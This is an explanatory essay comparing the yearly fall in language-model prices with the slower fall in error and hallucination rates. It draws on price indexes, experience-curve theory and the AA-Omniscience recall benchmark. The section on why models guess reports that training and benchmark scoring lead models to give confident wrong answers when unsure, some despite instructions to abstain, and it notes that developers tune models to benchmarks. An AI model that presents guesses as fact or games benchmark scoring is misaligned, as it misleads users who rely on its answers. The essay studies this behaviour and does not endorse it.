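# Why reliability may improve more slowly than cost in language models

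## What is being compared when cost and reliability are set side by side?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, such as an answer, a summary or working code. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic train these models and sell access to them, and buyers care about what an answer costs and how often it is wrong. Both have improved quickly since 2022, but people disagree about whether they have improved at the same pace, partly because the two are measured in different units.

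### Tokens, price and cost

Language models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. Sellers quote prices per million tokens, with separate rates for input tokens (what the customer sends), output tokens (what the model generates) and cached tokens (earlier input that the system reuses). Many recent models also generate hidden reasoning tokens, in which they work through the problem before giving the visible answer. Customers pay for these at the output rate, so even a short reply can be expensive. A lower price per token does not always make a task cheaper, so OpenAI advises customers to compare the total cost of completing it.

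The cost of a job also depends on which tokens it uses. An agent, a language model that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task, reprocesses the whole conversation at every step, and nearly all of that text comes from the cache. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, put cached tokens at 96 to 99% of a coding agent's token spending. In September 2026 Anthropic cut the cached rate for its Fable model by 75% and left the input and output rates unchanged. Woolf estimates that the cost of using the model fell by 70 to 75%, but anyone tracking only the input and output rates would have seen no change.

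Inference cost is the cost of running a trained model on a request, not of training it. Outsiders usually see only the price, which includes the seller's margin and can change by a different amount. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% price cut for the company's small model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Its notice to developers, *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, credited engineering work that had lowered serving costs by 20% and made token generation over 15% more efficient. Even if those gains compound, they save only roughly 30%. The rest of the price cut may have come from other savings or a thinner margin. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) pointed to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

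Margins can also widen. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026), citing the company's share-sale filing, reports that Anthropic earned about 40 cents of revenue per dollar spent on computing in early 2025 and $2.08 in the June quarter of 2026. That spending includes training, so the ratio is not a margin on inference. But it rose about fivefold in under two years, which is reason enough not to infer cost directly from price.

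Researchers who want a long price series usually track the quality-adjusted price, which is the lowest price at a given date of a model that reaches a fixed score on a benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme). The research group Epoch AI built such series by taking an older model's score and finding the cheapest model that matched or beat it at each later date. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, at $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored 53% at 12 cents per million tokens. Prices can also be compared per task. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* reports OpenAI's claim that Luna matched the leading models of a year earlier and did for about 6 cents the work that had cost a dollar with those models.

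### Errors, reliability and nines

The error rate is the share of attempts that end in a wrong or unacceptable result. A hallucination is a narrower kind of failure, in which a model presents a false or unsupported statement as fact. Models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining (declining to answer or saying "I don't know"), so the choice of measure matters. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 70 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 10. Its error rate is 20% if an abstention is acceptable and 30% if the user needed an answer. If the next version gets 70 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 20, hallucinations have halved, but the error rate for a user who needed an answer is still 30%.

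Reliability means how dependably a system gives acceptable results. Some measurements of it capture a low error rate and others capture consistency across runs, and a trend in one need not appear in the other. Suppose two systems each succeed 90% of the time, but the first always fails on the same tenth of the tasks, while the second has a one in ten chance of failing on any task. Users can learn which tasks not to give the first system, but they have to check everything the second one does. Running the second system again may fix a failure, but rerunning the first doesn't help.

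Accuracy in percentage points is a poor guide to either cost or reliability. Engineers measure reliability in nines, and each additional nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, cuts the error rate tenfold.

| Success rate | Gain in points | Error rate | Errors cut by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 59% | 9 | 50% to 41% | 1.2 |
| 90% to 99% | 9 | 10% to 1% | 10 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 0.9 | 1% to 0.1% | 10 |

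A gain of nine percentage points is modest in the middle of the scale, but going from 90% to 99% cuts the error rate by a factor of ten. Percentage points can also make steady progress look like a stall. A model family that goes from 90% to 95%, then 97.5%, then 98.75% shows shrinking gains on a linear chart, although its error rate halves each time. A reader who compares that flattening line with a chart of prices on a logarithmic scale may wrongly conclude that reliability has stopped improving.

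### The experience curve

Manufacturers have known for about a century that things get cheaper as more of them are made. The usual description is the experience curve, a power law linking cost, or another attribute, to the cumulative amount produced or used:

X = K·N^(−b)

Here N is the cumulative number of units, X is the cost of the Nth unit, K is the cost of the first, and the exponent b sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling N multiplies X by 2^(−b), whatever the starting value of N. The learning rate is the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling, 1 − 2^(−b). With b = 0.32, 2^(−0.32) is about 0.80, so each doubling cuts the unit cost by about 20%.

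The 80% figure comes from early aircraft assembly. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (1964) reports that the fourth plane took 80% as much direct labour as the second, the eighth 80% as much as the fourth, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth. By the formula, the tenth plane should take 10^(−0.32), or 48%, of the labour of the first, which fits the article's remark that it took less than half. The Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, coined the name "experience curve" in 1966. Henderson explains in *The Experience Curve* that the firm wanted to distinguish the pattern in total cost from the older "learning curve", which covered only labour. Its main evidence came from semiconductors, some of whose prices fell by about 25% each time cumulative output doubled.

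The learning-curve formula can be applied to measures other than cost. Compton, Dunlap and Heim (1992), in *Improving Quality Through the Concept of Learning Curves*, proposed similar curves for defects and found that defects in light bulbs, small motors and iron castings fell as cumulative output grew. They could not tell from their data whether a power law, an exponential or a straight line fitted best. Their version also allows for a floor, a level that quality approaches but does not pass, which could matter a great deal for error rates.

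Experience curves run on units produced, whereas claims about language models run on years. Converting one into the other takes a single step. If cumulative experience grows exponentially at rate g, so that N(t) = N₀·e^(gt), then substitution gives

X(t) = K·N₀^(−b)·e^(−b·g·t)

and the attribute falls exponentially in time at rate b·g. Sahal noted this in 1979. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, checked it on 62 technologies and found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that the exponents came out close to what the identity predicts. This helps to explain why Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, could describe the costs of 53 technologies as tending to fall exponentially, each at its own rate.

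How fast cost falls each year depends heavily on g, the growth rate of cumulative experience. With b fixed at 0.32, cost falls by about 2% a year if experience grows by 7% a year, by 20% if it doubles every year, and by roughly half if it grows tenfold every year. *From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) reports nearly equal learning rates for space launch, which gets 21.2% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative payload, and solar panels, which get 20.2% cheaper with each doubling of installed capacity. But solar capacity went through many more doublings, so between 1975 and 2023 the price of solar panels fell by 99.8% and the cost of launch by 85.3%, or about 12% a year against 4%.

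For a language model's price to fall tenfold a year on the aircraft curve, where b = 0.32, cumulative use would have to grow about 1,300-fold every year. A price that falls that fast therefore implies either a much larger exponent or a cause other than accumulated use. When cost and errors are tracked for the same technology against the same measure of experience, they share the same g, so any difference in their yearly rates comes from a difference in their exponents. Between technologies, g can differ, so ranking them by learning rate per doubling can give a different order from ranking them by rate per year.

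None of this shows that use causes improvement. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) point out in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that when experience grows at a constant rate, an experience curve and a simple time trend fit the data equally well.

### A common unit

The simplest way to compare the two trends is by the factor by which cost or the error rate falls each year. An 80% price cut is a factor of 5, and a drop in the error rate from 10% to 5% is a factor of 2. For example, if cost falls tenfold in a year while the error rate halves, a task that cost a dollar and failed one time in ten will cost ten cents and fail one time in twenty.

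| Year | Cost per task | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | 10% |
| 1 | $0.10 | 5% |
| 2 | $0.01 | 2.5% |
| 3 | $0.001 | 1.25% |

Halving an error rate every year is fast by most standards, but at that pace, adding a nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) takes 3.3 years, during which the cost falls about 2,000-fold. If cost and error rate both followed experience curves based on the same cumulative use, the exponent for cost would be 3.3 times the exponent for errors.

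Even when expressed in the same unit, the cost and reliability trends may describe different models. A quality-adjusted price tracks the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while error trends usually track the newest models, whatever their price. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a fixed score fell five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running the record-setting model on a benchmark rose three- to eighteenfold in the same dataset. Some of the improvement in the best models' error rates has therefore come from spending more to run them.

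A fairer comparison is between the fall in the price of a given score and the fall in the error rate at a fixed price. The regressions in the same study allow a rough version of it. They measure scores in log-odds, and when errors are rare, halving the odds of a wrong answer nearly halves the error rate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, the coefficients imply that the odds of a wrong answer fell about 3.7-fold a year for models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. With the cost of running the benchmark held constant, the odds fell only about twofold a year, while the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold. On a mock version of the AIME, a mathematics competition, the odds of a wrong answer fell about ninefold a year at constant cost, and the price of a given score fell 11.7-fold. The gap was therefore wide on science questions and small on mathematics. These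 estimates are loose (the 90% interval for the mathematics price runs from 5-fold to 26-fold), and many of the scores were well below 90%, where the odds of a wrong answer fall faster than the error rate. If half the answers are wrong at first, for example, a ninefold fall in the odds leaves 10% wrong, which is only a fivefold fall in the error rate.

A fall in cost and a gain in reliability can also be the same improvement measured in two ways. Suppose that on any given day spending ten times as much on a task halves the errors, and that errors at a fixed price halve every year. Next year's buyer can keep the old budget and get half the errors, or keep the old error rate and pay a tenth of the price. These are the same two factors as in the table, but only one improvement has taken place. The factors differ in this example only because extra spending adds so little reliability. How much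 it adds depends on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that scores rise substantially as models get larger token budgets, by amounts that vary sharply from one benchmark to another.

### The hypothesis and what would count against it

The hypothesis is that language models' error rate on a given kind of task falls by a smaller factor each year than the price of an answer of a given quality does. Errors could still fall quickly under this hypothesis, as long as prices fall faster.

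The most direct evidence against the claim that reliability improves more slowly than cost would be error rates on a fixed set of tasks falling by as large a yearly factor as prices over the same years, especially if the price of the models stayed constant. The mathematics figures above come close to that. The claim would also be weaker if much of the recent fall in prices came from competition reducing margins. Inference cost would then have fallen more slowly than price, and the gap in the underlying technology would be smaller than price lists suggest.

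Faulty tests could also produce misleading support for the hypothesis. If 2% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 98%, so measured error rates level off near 2% even as real ones approach zero. Finally, the hypothesis may hold for some types of error but not others. Hallucination rates, for example, could fall more slowly than prices while failure rates on coding tasks keep pace with prices.

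## How fast is the cost of running language models falling?

By different estimates, the price of an answer of a given quality is falling by anywhere from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers build the price series.

### Building a price series

For each series, Epoch AI took the score of a model that had just set a record and kept each later model that reached that score at a lower price than any model before it. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of price against release date. The slope of that line gives the factor by which the price fell each year.

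The price series for matching GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, contains six models. Prices are per million tokens, assuming three input tokens for every output token.

| Release | Model | Price | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 50% |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 36% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 33% |
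| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 39% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 53% |

The fitted line falls about 40-fold a year, while comparing only the first and last prices gives about 27-fold. The rates differ because the line starts at $53, above GPT-4's actual price, and ends at 8 cents, below Phi 4's. The price fell 46-fold in eleven weeks in the spring of 2024, then hardly moved for seven months. These prices are also for a low level of performance. A model at this threshold gets two thirds of GPQA questions wrong, and guessing among the four possible answers would score about 25%.

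Across six benchmarks and a range of starting scores, Epoch found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The 9-fold rate matches the series for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, where the price fell from $3.25 to 12 cents in 18 months. The 900-fold rate matches the series for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, where the price fell from $7.50 to 12 cents in seven months. That 63-fold fall, measured across four models, amounts to roughly 900-fold a year only if the same pace lasts for twelve months. Epoch warned that the fastest declines were all recent and might not persist.

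All of these series end between 7 and 18 cents per million tokens, whatever the benchmark or starting score. How steeply they fall therefore depends largely on the first model's price and how soon a cheap model matched its score. If a series starts on the day a model sets a record, the measured decline also includes the loss of that model's price premium.

### Why later estimates are lower

Gundlach and colleagues found a five- to tenfold yearly fall, which is much slower than Epoch's median. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price of those tokens, then estimated how the total cost of reaching a given score changed over time. Besides the science and mathematics results, they report a 4.7-fold yearly fall on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug fixes from real software projects. That estimate rests on only 13 data points and has a 90% interval of 0.7 to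 32, so the cost of reaching a given coding score may not have fallen at all.

They give three reasons for the difference from Epoch's results. One is that the cost of the whole job includes the extra tokens that newer models use, especially reasoning models. For six of its trends, Epoch had found that switching from token prices to total cost changed the yearly factor by at most a factor of two. But Epoch's analysis left out reasoning models, whose token use grew most.

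The estimates may also differ because they cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues used prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and they suggest that earlier data may reflect unusually rapid change in a young market. Epoch's own results don't fit that explanation well, because its median rate rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year when it dropped all models from before January 2024. If timing explains the gap, the slowdown probably came during 2025, after Epoch's series ended.

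The third reason, sample size, is more convincing. Each of Epoch's lines is based on only four to nine prices, so one very cheap model can change its slope a lot. Gundlach and colleagues use 53 prices for their main science estimate and 42 for their main mathematics estimate.

Both studies found that prices fall fastest for high scores. In the later one, the price of a score in the top band on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest band. So the rate depends on the task. Work that only the best models could do a year ago has become much cheaper, while the price of work that small models could already do has less room to fall.

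Epoch AI has since moved towards the lower figure. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), it puts the fall at "very roughly" five- to tenfold a year and concedes that its earlier analysis was probably unusually vulnerable to models being tuned to benchmarks. In its example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Because each GPT-5.2 token cost roughly three times as much, the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, which is about fivefold a year. A series based on token prices would have shown an increase.

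### What makes a given score cheaper

Better chips account for a fairly small part of the decline. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more computing performance each year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, better chips alone would take almost six years to cut costs tenfold. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

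These figures use manufacturers' specified peak speeds. Running a language model also depends on memory and communication between chips, which may have improved faster. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Those are totals rather than amounts per dollar, but they suggest the 49% figure could understate chips' contribution.

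Gundlach and colleagues compared all models with open-weight ones to separate the other causes. Competition among the companies that host an open-weight model should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They treated the faster price decline among closed models as an effect of competition, and the decline that remained after accounting for cheaper hardware as algorithmic progress. Their estimates for the most cost-effective models imply the following breakdown.

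| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond (science) | Mock AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Fall in price, open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Ratio of the two, attributed to competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Remainder, attributed to algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Multiplying the last three rows gives the first. The hardware row uses an older estimate, but replacing it with the newer 49% figure still leaves a factor of about 3.1 for algorithms on both benchmarks.

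The competition row is less certain because it depends on open and closed models having improved at the same technical pace. The developers of closed models may instead have made faster progress in mathematics. Epoch AI found no clear evidence that shrinking margins had driven prices down, and Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing has risen. If competition did cause part of the fall, that part will end once prices reach the competitive level, while technical progress could go on for longer, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues noted in an earlier post.

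"Algorithms" here covers everything except hardware and competition, including the shift to smaller models. The cost of running a model depends largely on its number of active parameters (the numerical values it uses to produce each token), since the chips have to fetch those values from memory and calculate with them. Developers have found two main ways to get the same score with fewer active parameters. In distillation, they train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In a mixture-of-experts design, a large model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

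Other techniques make each parameter cheaper to run. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Developers have also trained models to reason in fewer tokens, as in the FrontierMath example.

Small models may also be less reliable than their benchmark scores suggest. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle overall and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. If so, a cheap model with the same score as an older, larger one may fail more often on unfamiliar work. The price of a given level of reliability would then have fallen more slowly than the price of a given score.

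### Why the best models cost more to run

The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen, but the cost of running the record-holding model has risen 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues base that range on only five to seven record-setting models for each benchmark.

Recent record-setting models have tended to be larger, which makes each token more expensive to produce, and they generate far more tokens while reasoning. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the better score costs ten times what the earlier one did. In December 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

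Reinforcement learning, which developers now use to train models, adds to this. A model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. Epoch AI agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord that this improves models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but longer outputs add to the cost of every use.

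High launch costs may not last, however. In an example from Epoch, a job costs $50,000 with the first model that can do it. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. Some declines have been faster. On the mock AIME, models that cost about ten cents to run through the benchmark matched what models costing about a dollar had achieved roughly three months earlier. But on GPQA Diamond, progress among models below a fixed cost has levelled off.

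Buyers who are satisfied with last year's error rate will therefore see most of the savings, but those who need the lowest available error rate may have to keep paying for the newest and most expensive model. They won't see a tenfold price cut each year.

### Prices in 2025 and 2026

List prices have fallen sharply, even when they are not adjusted for quality. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price of input tokens dropped from about $30 per million in early 2023 to less than 50 cents in early 2026, a fall of about fourfold a year. Part of the decline came from the growing number of small models on sale.

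More recent data cover what companies actually pay. Fortune (2026), citing the corporate spending platform Ramp, reported in September that American businesses were paying 68 cents per million tokens, down from a peak of $1.15 in March. At that pace, the price would fall a little under threefold a year. But measuring from a peak exaggerates the trend, and some of the saving came from a shift away from the most advanced models, whose share of usage fell from 53% in early August to 45% in September.

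The lowest recent estimate of the decline comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which built a price index like those that statistical agencies use for computers. Zhu combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one measure of capability and estimated how list prices changed from month to month for models of equal capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7. Other ways of handling errors in the capability measure gave factors between 1.4 and 2.4. Nearly all of the decline came in 2025, in steps as new models entered the market, and the index didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026.

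Zhu's index covers all the models on sale, whereas the other studies follow the most cost-effective ones. That doesn't fully explain the gap, because even the lowest price for a model above the January 2025 median for capability fell by a factor of only about 1.6 a year. Measuring price per token probably matters more, since it misses any savings from models that need fewer tokens. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish a decline, but those results relied on token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026. The series ends before Anthropic's price cut in September.

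Zhu also found that six of the nine older benchmarks that could be tested showed signs consistent with their questions having leaked into training data. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it cut the fastest of Zhu's estimates from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold a year. If leaked questions inflate newer models' scores, studies that rely on the same benchmarks will also overstate how fast prices are falling.

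Epoch AI's newest estimate, from September 2026, is that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year. According to Zhu's description of the research behind that figure, Emberson and Roodman tracked the cost of completing tasks since 2023 across different models, reasoning settings and token budgets. A buyer who always chooses the cheapest suitable combination saves more than one who sticks to a model's default settings, so this approach should give a faster decline than Zhu's.

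### The cost of a correct answer

None of these prices includes the cost of attempts that fail. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) proposes a measure that does, which is the expected spending needed to get one correct answer:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt ÷ probability that the attempt succeeds

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability R, a model needs 1/R attempts on average to get a correct answer. The cost-of-pass is infinite for a problem the model can never solve.

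Suppose that GPT-4 and Phi 4 each use 1,000 tokens on a science question, at the prices in the first table. An attempt costs 3.75 cents with GPT-4 and 0.012 cents with Phi 4. Treating their scores of 33% and 53% as the chance of success on every question gives:

- GPT-4: 3.75 ÷ 0.33 = 11.4 cents per correct answer
- Phi 4: 0.012 ÷ 0.53 = 0.023 cents per correct answer

The cost of a correct answer fell about 500-fold in 21 months, while the price of an attempt fell 313-fold. In practice, success rates differ between questions, and both models may always fail on the hardest ones.

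At high success rates, cost-of-pass changes little when reliability improves. Raising the success rate from 90% to 99% removes nine tenths of the errors but lowers the cost-of-pass by only 9%, while halving the price of an attempt lowers it by 50%. The measure also assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer for free and that a wrong one does no harm beyond the price of the wasted attempt, so it works well for code with a complete set of tests but poorly for medical advice. Using cheap extra attempts to reduce errors also depends on being able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

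### A range for the yearly fall

A reasonable estimate is that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year for buyers who switch to the most cost-effective model. This range fits the results from 2024 and 2025 that count every token used, and Epoch's 13-fold estimate isn't far above it. Epoch's earlier figures of 50-fold and more came from short series with few models, so they are a poor guide to a typical year. Judging by open-weight models, inference cost has probably fallen more slowly than price, at closer to fivefold a year.

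The lower half of the range looks safer for 2026, given Zhu's flat index and the doubts about benchmark scores. For tasks that small models could already handle, even a fivefold fall is probably too high an estimate. To keep pace with a five- to tenfold fall in price, a 10% error rate would have to drop to 1–2% within a year.

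## Are language models making fewer false statements?

Language models are making fewer false statements on most measures, but the improvement has been slower than the fall in prices, which have dropped five- to tenfold a year. The best evidence comes from a test of factual recall that ran unchanged for most of a year. OpenAI's wrong answers on it fell about 2.4-fold a year. Google's fell about sevenfold, but only because its models declined to answer far more questions. There is less evidence on summaries and web search, and some of it suggests that false statements have increased.

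### Where false statements arise

In a recall test, a model answers factual questions from what it learned in training, without documents or tools. In a summarisation test, it gets a text to summarise, and a hallucination is anything in the summary that the text doesn't support. A model with web search finds its own sources, and it can misread them or rely on an unreliable one.

Researchers also differ in whether they calculate hallucination rates per answer or per claim. A 5% rate could mean that one answer in twenty contains a false claim, or that one claim in twenty is false. If an answer makes twenty claims and each has an independent 5% chance of being false, the answer has a 64% chance of containing at least one false claim.

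### Wrong answers from memory

The most detailed recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a date or a number. The researchers tried the questions on leading models to make sure they were hard. The model is told to answer only if it is confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. A second language model then marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

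Two of the measures are:

accuracy = correct ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate leaves out questions the model got right. It therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one, which is very different from how often its answers are wrong.

A model with 68% accuracy and a 70% hallucination rate fails to answer 32% of the questions correctly. It gives a wrong answer to 70% of those, so it is wrong on about 22% of all questions. If none of its answers are partly correct, it answers about 90% of the questions, and about a quarter of those answers are wrong.

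Two models can have very different hallucination rates and still give about the same number of wrong answers. On the original test, the small model Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy and a 26% hallucination rate, so it was wrong on 22% of questions. Claude Fable 5.1, a much stronger model, had 67% accuracy and was wrong on 24%, judging by the scores on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. But its hallucination rate was about 73%, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions a model didn't answer correctly, and Fable left far fewer questions unanswered.

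A model's hallucination rate can rise when it learns something. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong and abstains on 30. It gave wrong answers to 20 of the 50 questions it didn't get right, so its hallucination rate is 40%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had skipped, the rate rises to 20 out of 30, or 67%, although it makes no more mistakes than before.

The table shows how four leading models did on v1.1 of the test, which Artificial Analysis released in October 2026. Most of the figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The accuracy of Opus 5.5, the hallucination rate of Fable 5.1 and the last two columns are calculated from those figures. The last column leaves out partly correct answers.

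| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 22% | 24% |

OpenAI's models have relatively high hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, a hallucination rate of 59% and ranks it second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

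Which of these models is most reliable depends on what the user needs. Argon makes the fewest false statements, but it fails to give a correct answer 52% of the time, compared with 32% for Fable 5.1. Carbon's hallucination rate is almost three times Argon's, yet for every 100 questions it gives ten more right answers and only two or three more wrong ones. Most people would probably accept that trade. Because the questions are deliberately hard, all the models should make fewer mistakes in everyday use.

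### A year on the same questions

Results from the two versions of the test shouldn't be treated as one trend. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a 15% hallucination rate for Argon on the original test. A month later, Argon's rate on the new test was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's had gone from 51% to 50%. The corrections may explain some of Argon's drop. A model that rarely guesses makes few real mistakes, so faulty questions would account for a larger share of the mistakes marked against it.

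The original version allows a like-for-like comparison. The next table tracks the strongest models from three companies, and its yearly factors assume a steady rate of change between releases. The share of wrong answers comes from either the hallucination rate or the test's net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

| Models | Time between them | Wrong answers | Yearly fall | No correct answer | Yearly fall |
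|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 13 months | 49% to 19% | 2.4-fold | 61% to 37% | 1.6-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Fable 5.1 | About a year | 31% to 24% | 1.3-fold | 64% to 33% | 1.9-fold |
| Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon | 10 months | 40% to 7.5% | 7-fold | 44% to 50% | None |

Anthropic's newer models answer many more questions correctly than its older ones, but they still guess when they lack the answer. Google's newer model, Argon, guesses less than Gemini 3 Pro, and only Google's wrong answers fell as fast as prices. Argon also gives fewer right answers, so a user who needed an answer to every question would have been slightly worse off with it.

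These comparisons don't hold price constant, and some newer models are expensive. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that it cost about 60% more per task than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol makes a better comparison because its price of $10 per million output tokens is the same as GPT-5's at launch. Its scores on the original test imply that it answered about 20% of questions wrongly and failed to answer 38% correctly, a figure that includes the wrong answers. At that price, wrong answers fell about 2.2-fold a year, and failures to give a correct answer fell 1.5-fold. The odds of not getting a correct answer fell 2.3-fold a year, close to the twofold fall implied by Gundlach and colleagues' results for science questions at constant cost. This is only one pair of models, and they may use different numbers of tokens per question, but wrong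 answers and failures to give a correct answer both fell much more slowly than prices.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that pretraining makes some errors unavoidable and that later training rewards guessing. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text in a huge collection of documents. Spelling follows patterns, so a model that has seen enough text rarely misspells a word. But a model can't work out a little-known person's birthday from a pattern, so it has to have seen the date, probably more than once.

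Their proof links producing true statements to recognising them. If a model reliably produced correct birthdays, one could use its probabilities to sort correct birthdays from incorrect ones. So when the training data contain too little information to tell true statements from false ones, the model will produce some false ones.

For facts without a pattern, the minimum error rate in the proof is roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The share that appears once indicates how many other facts the data missed. More data can lower this minimum, and a model can avoid it by saying "I don't know".

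Later training could teach models to say "I don't know" more often, but most benchmarks discourage it. They typically give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. Developers who tune their models to do well on such benchmarks end up with models that guess when they are unsure.

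A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer loses k points and the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − k(1 − p)

Answering raises the expected score only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). AA-Omniscience's net score uses k = 1, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of nine points, it would have to be more than 90% sure. Kalai and co-authors suggest that benchmarks state the required confidence in their instructions, so that the same model can answer more or less readily as the task requires.

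Scoring has begun to change. Artificial Analysis (2026) now gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in its overall index of model capability, and avoiding hallucinations a weight of 5%. The results on that test also fit the theory fairly well. Some models guess on most of the questions they can't answer, even though they are instructed not to, as one would expect if training had taught them to guess. But the theory doesn't predict how quickly errors should fall.

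### How abstaining changes the trend

A model's hallucination rate can change a lot without the model learning anything. Suppose it knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly.

| Unknown questions it guesses on | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 64 | 36 | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 62 | 18 | 20 | 47% |
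| None | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0% |

Similarly, when GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol, the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%, and wrong answers fell from about 38% of questions to 19%. Right answers rose by only four percentage points, so about four fifths of the fall in wrong answers came from questions that the newer model skipped or answered only partly.

A newer model can also make more false statements than an older one, even when it gives more correct answers. OpenAI's system card for o3 (the developer's report on its tests of the model) includes results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The older o1 had 47% accuracy and a 16% hallucination rate, while o3 had 59% accuracy and a 33% hallucination rate. If both figures are shares of all questions, o1 gave no clear answer to 37% of them and o3 to only 8%. o3's higher accuracy could come from more knowledge or from more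 successful guesses.

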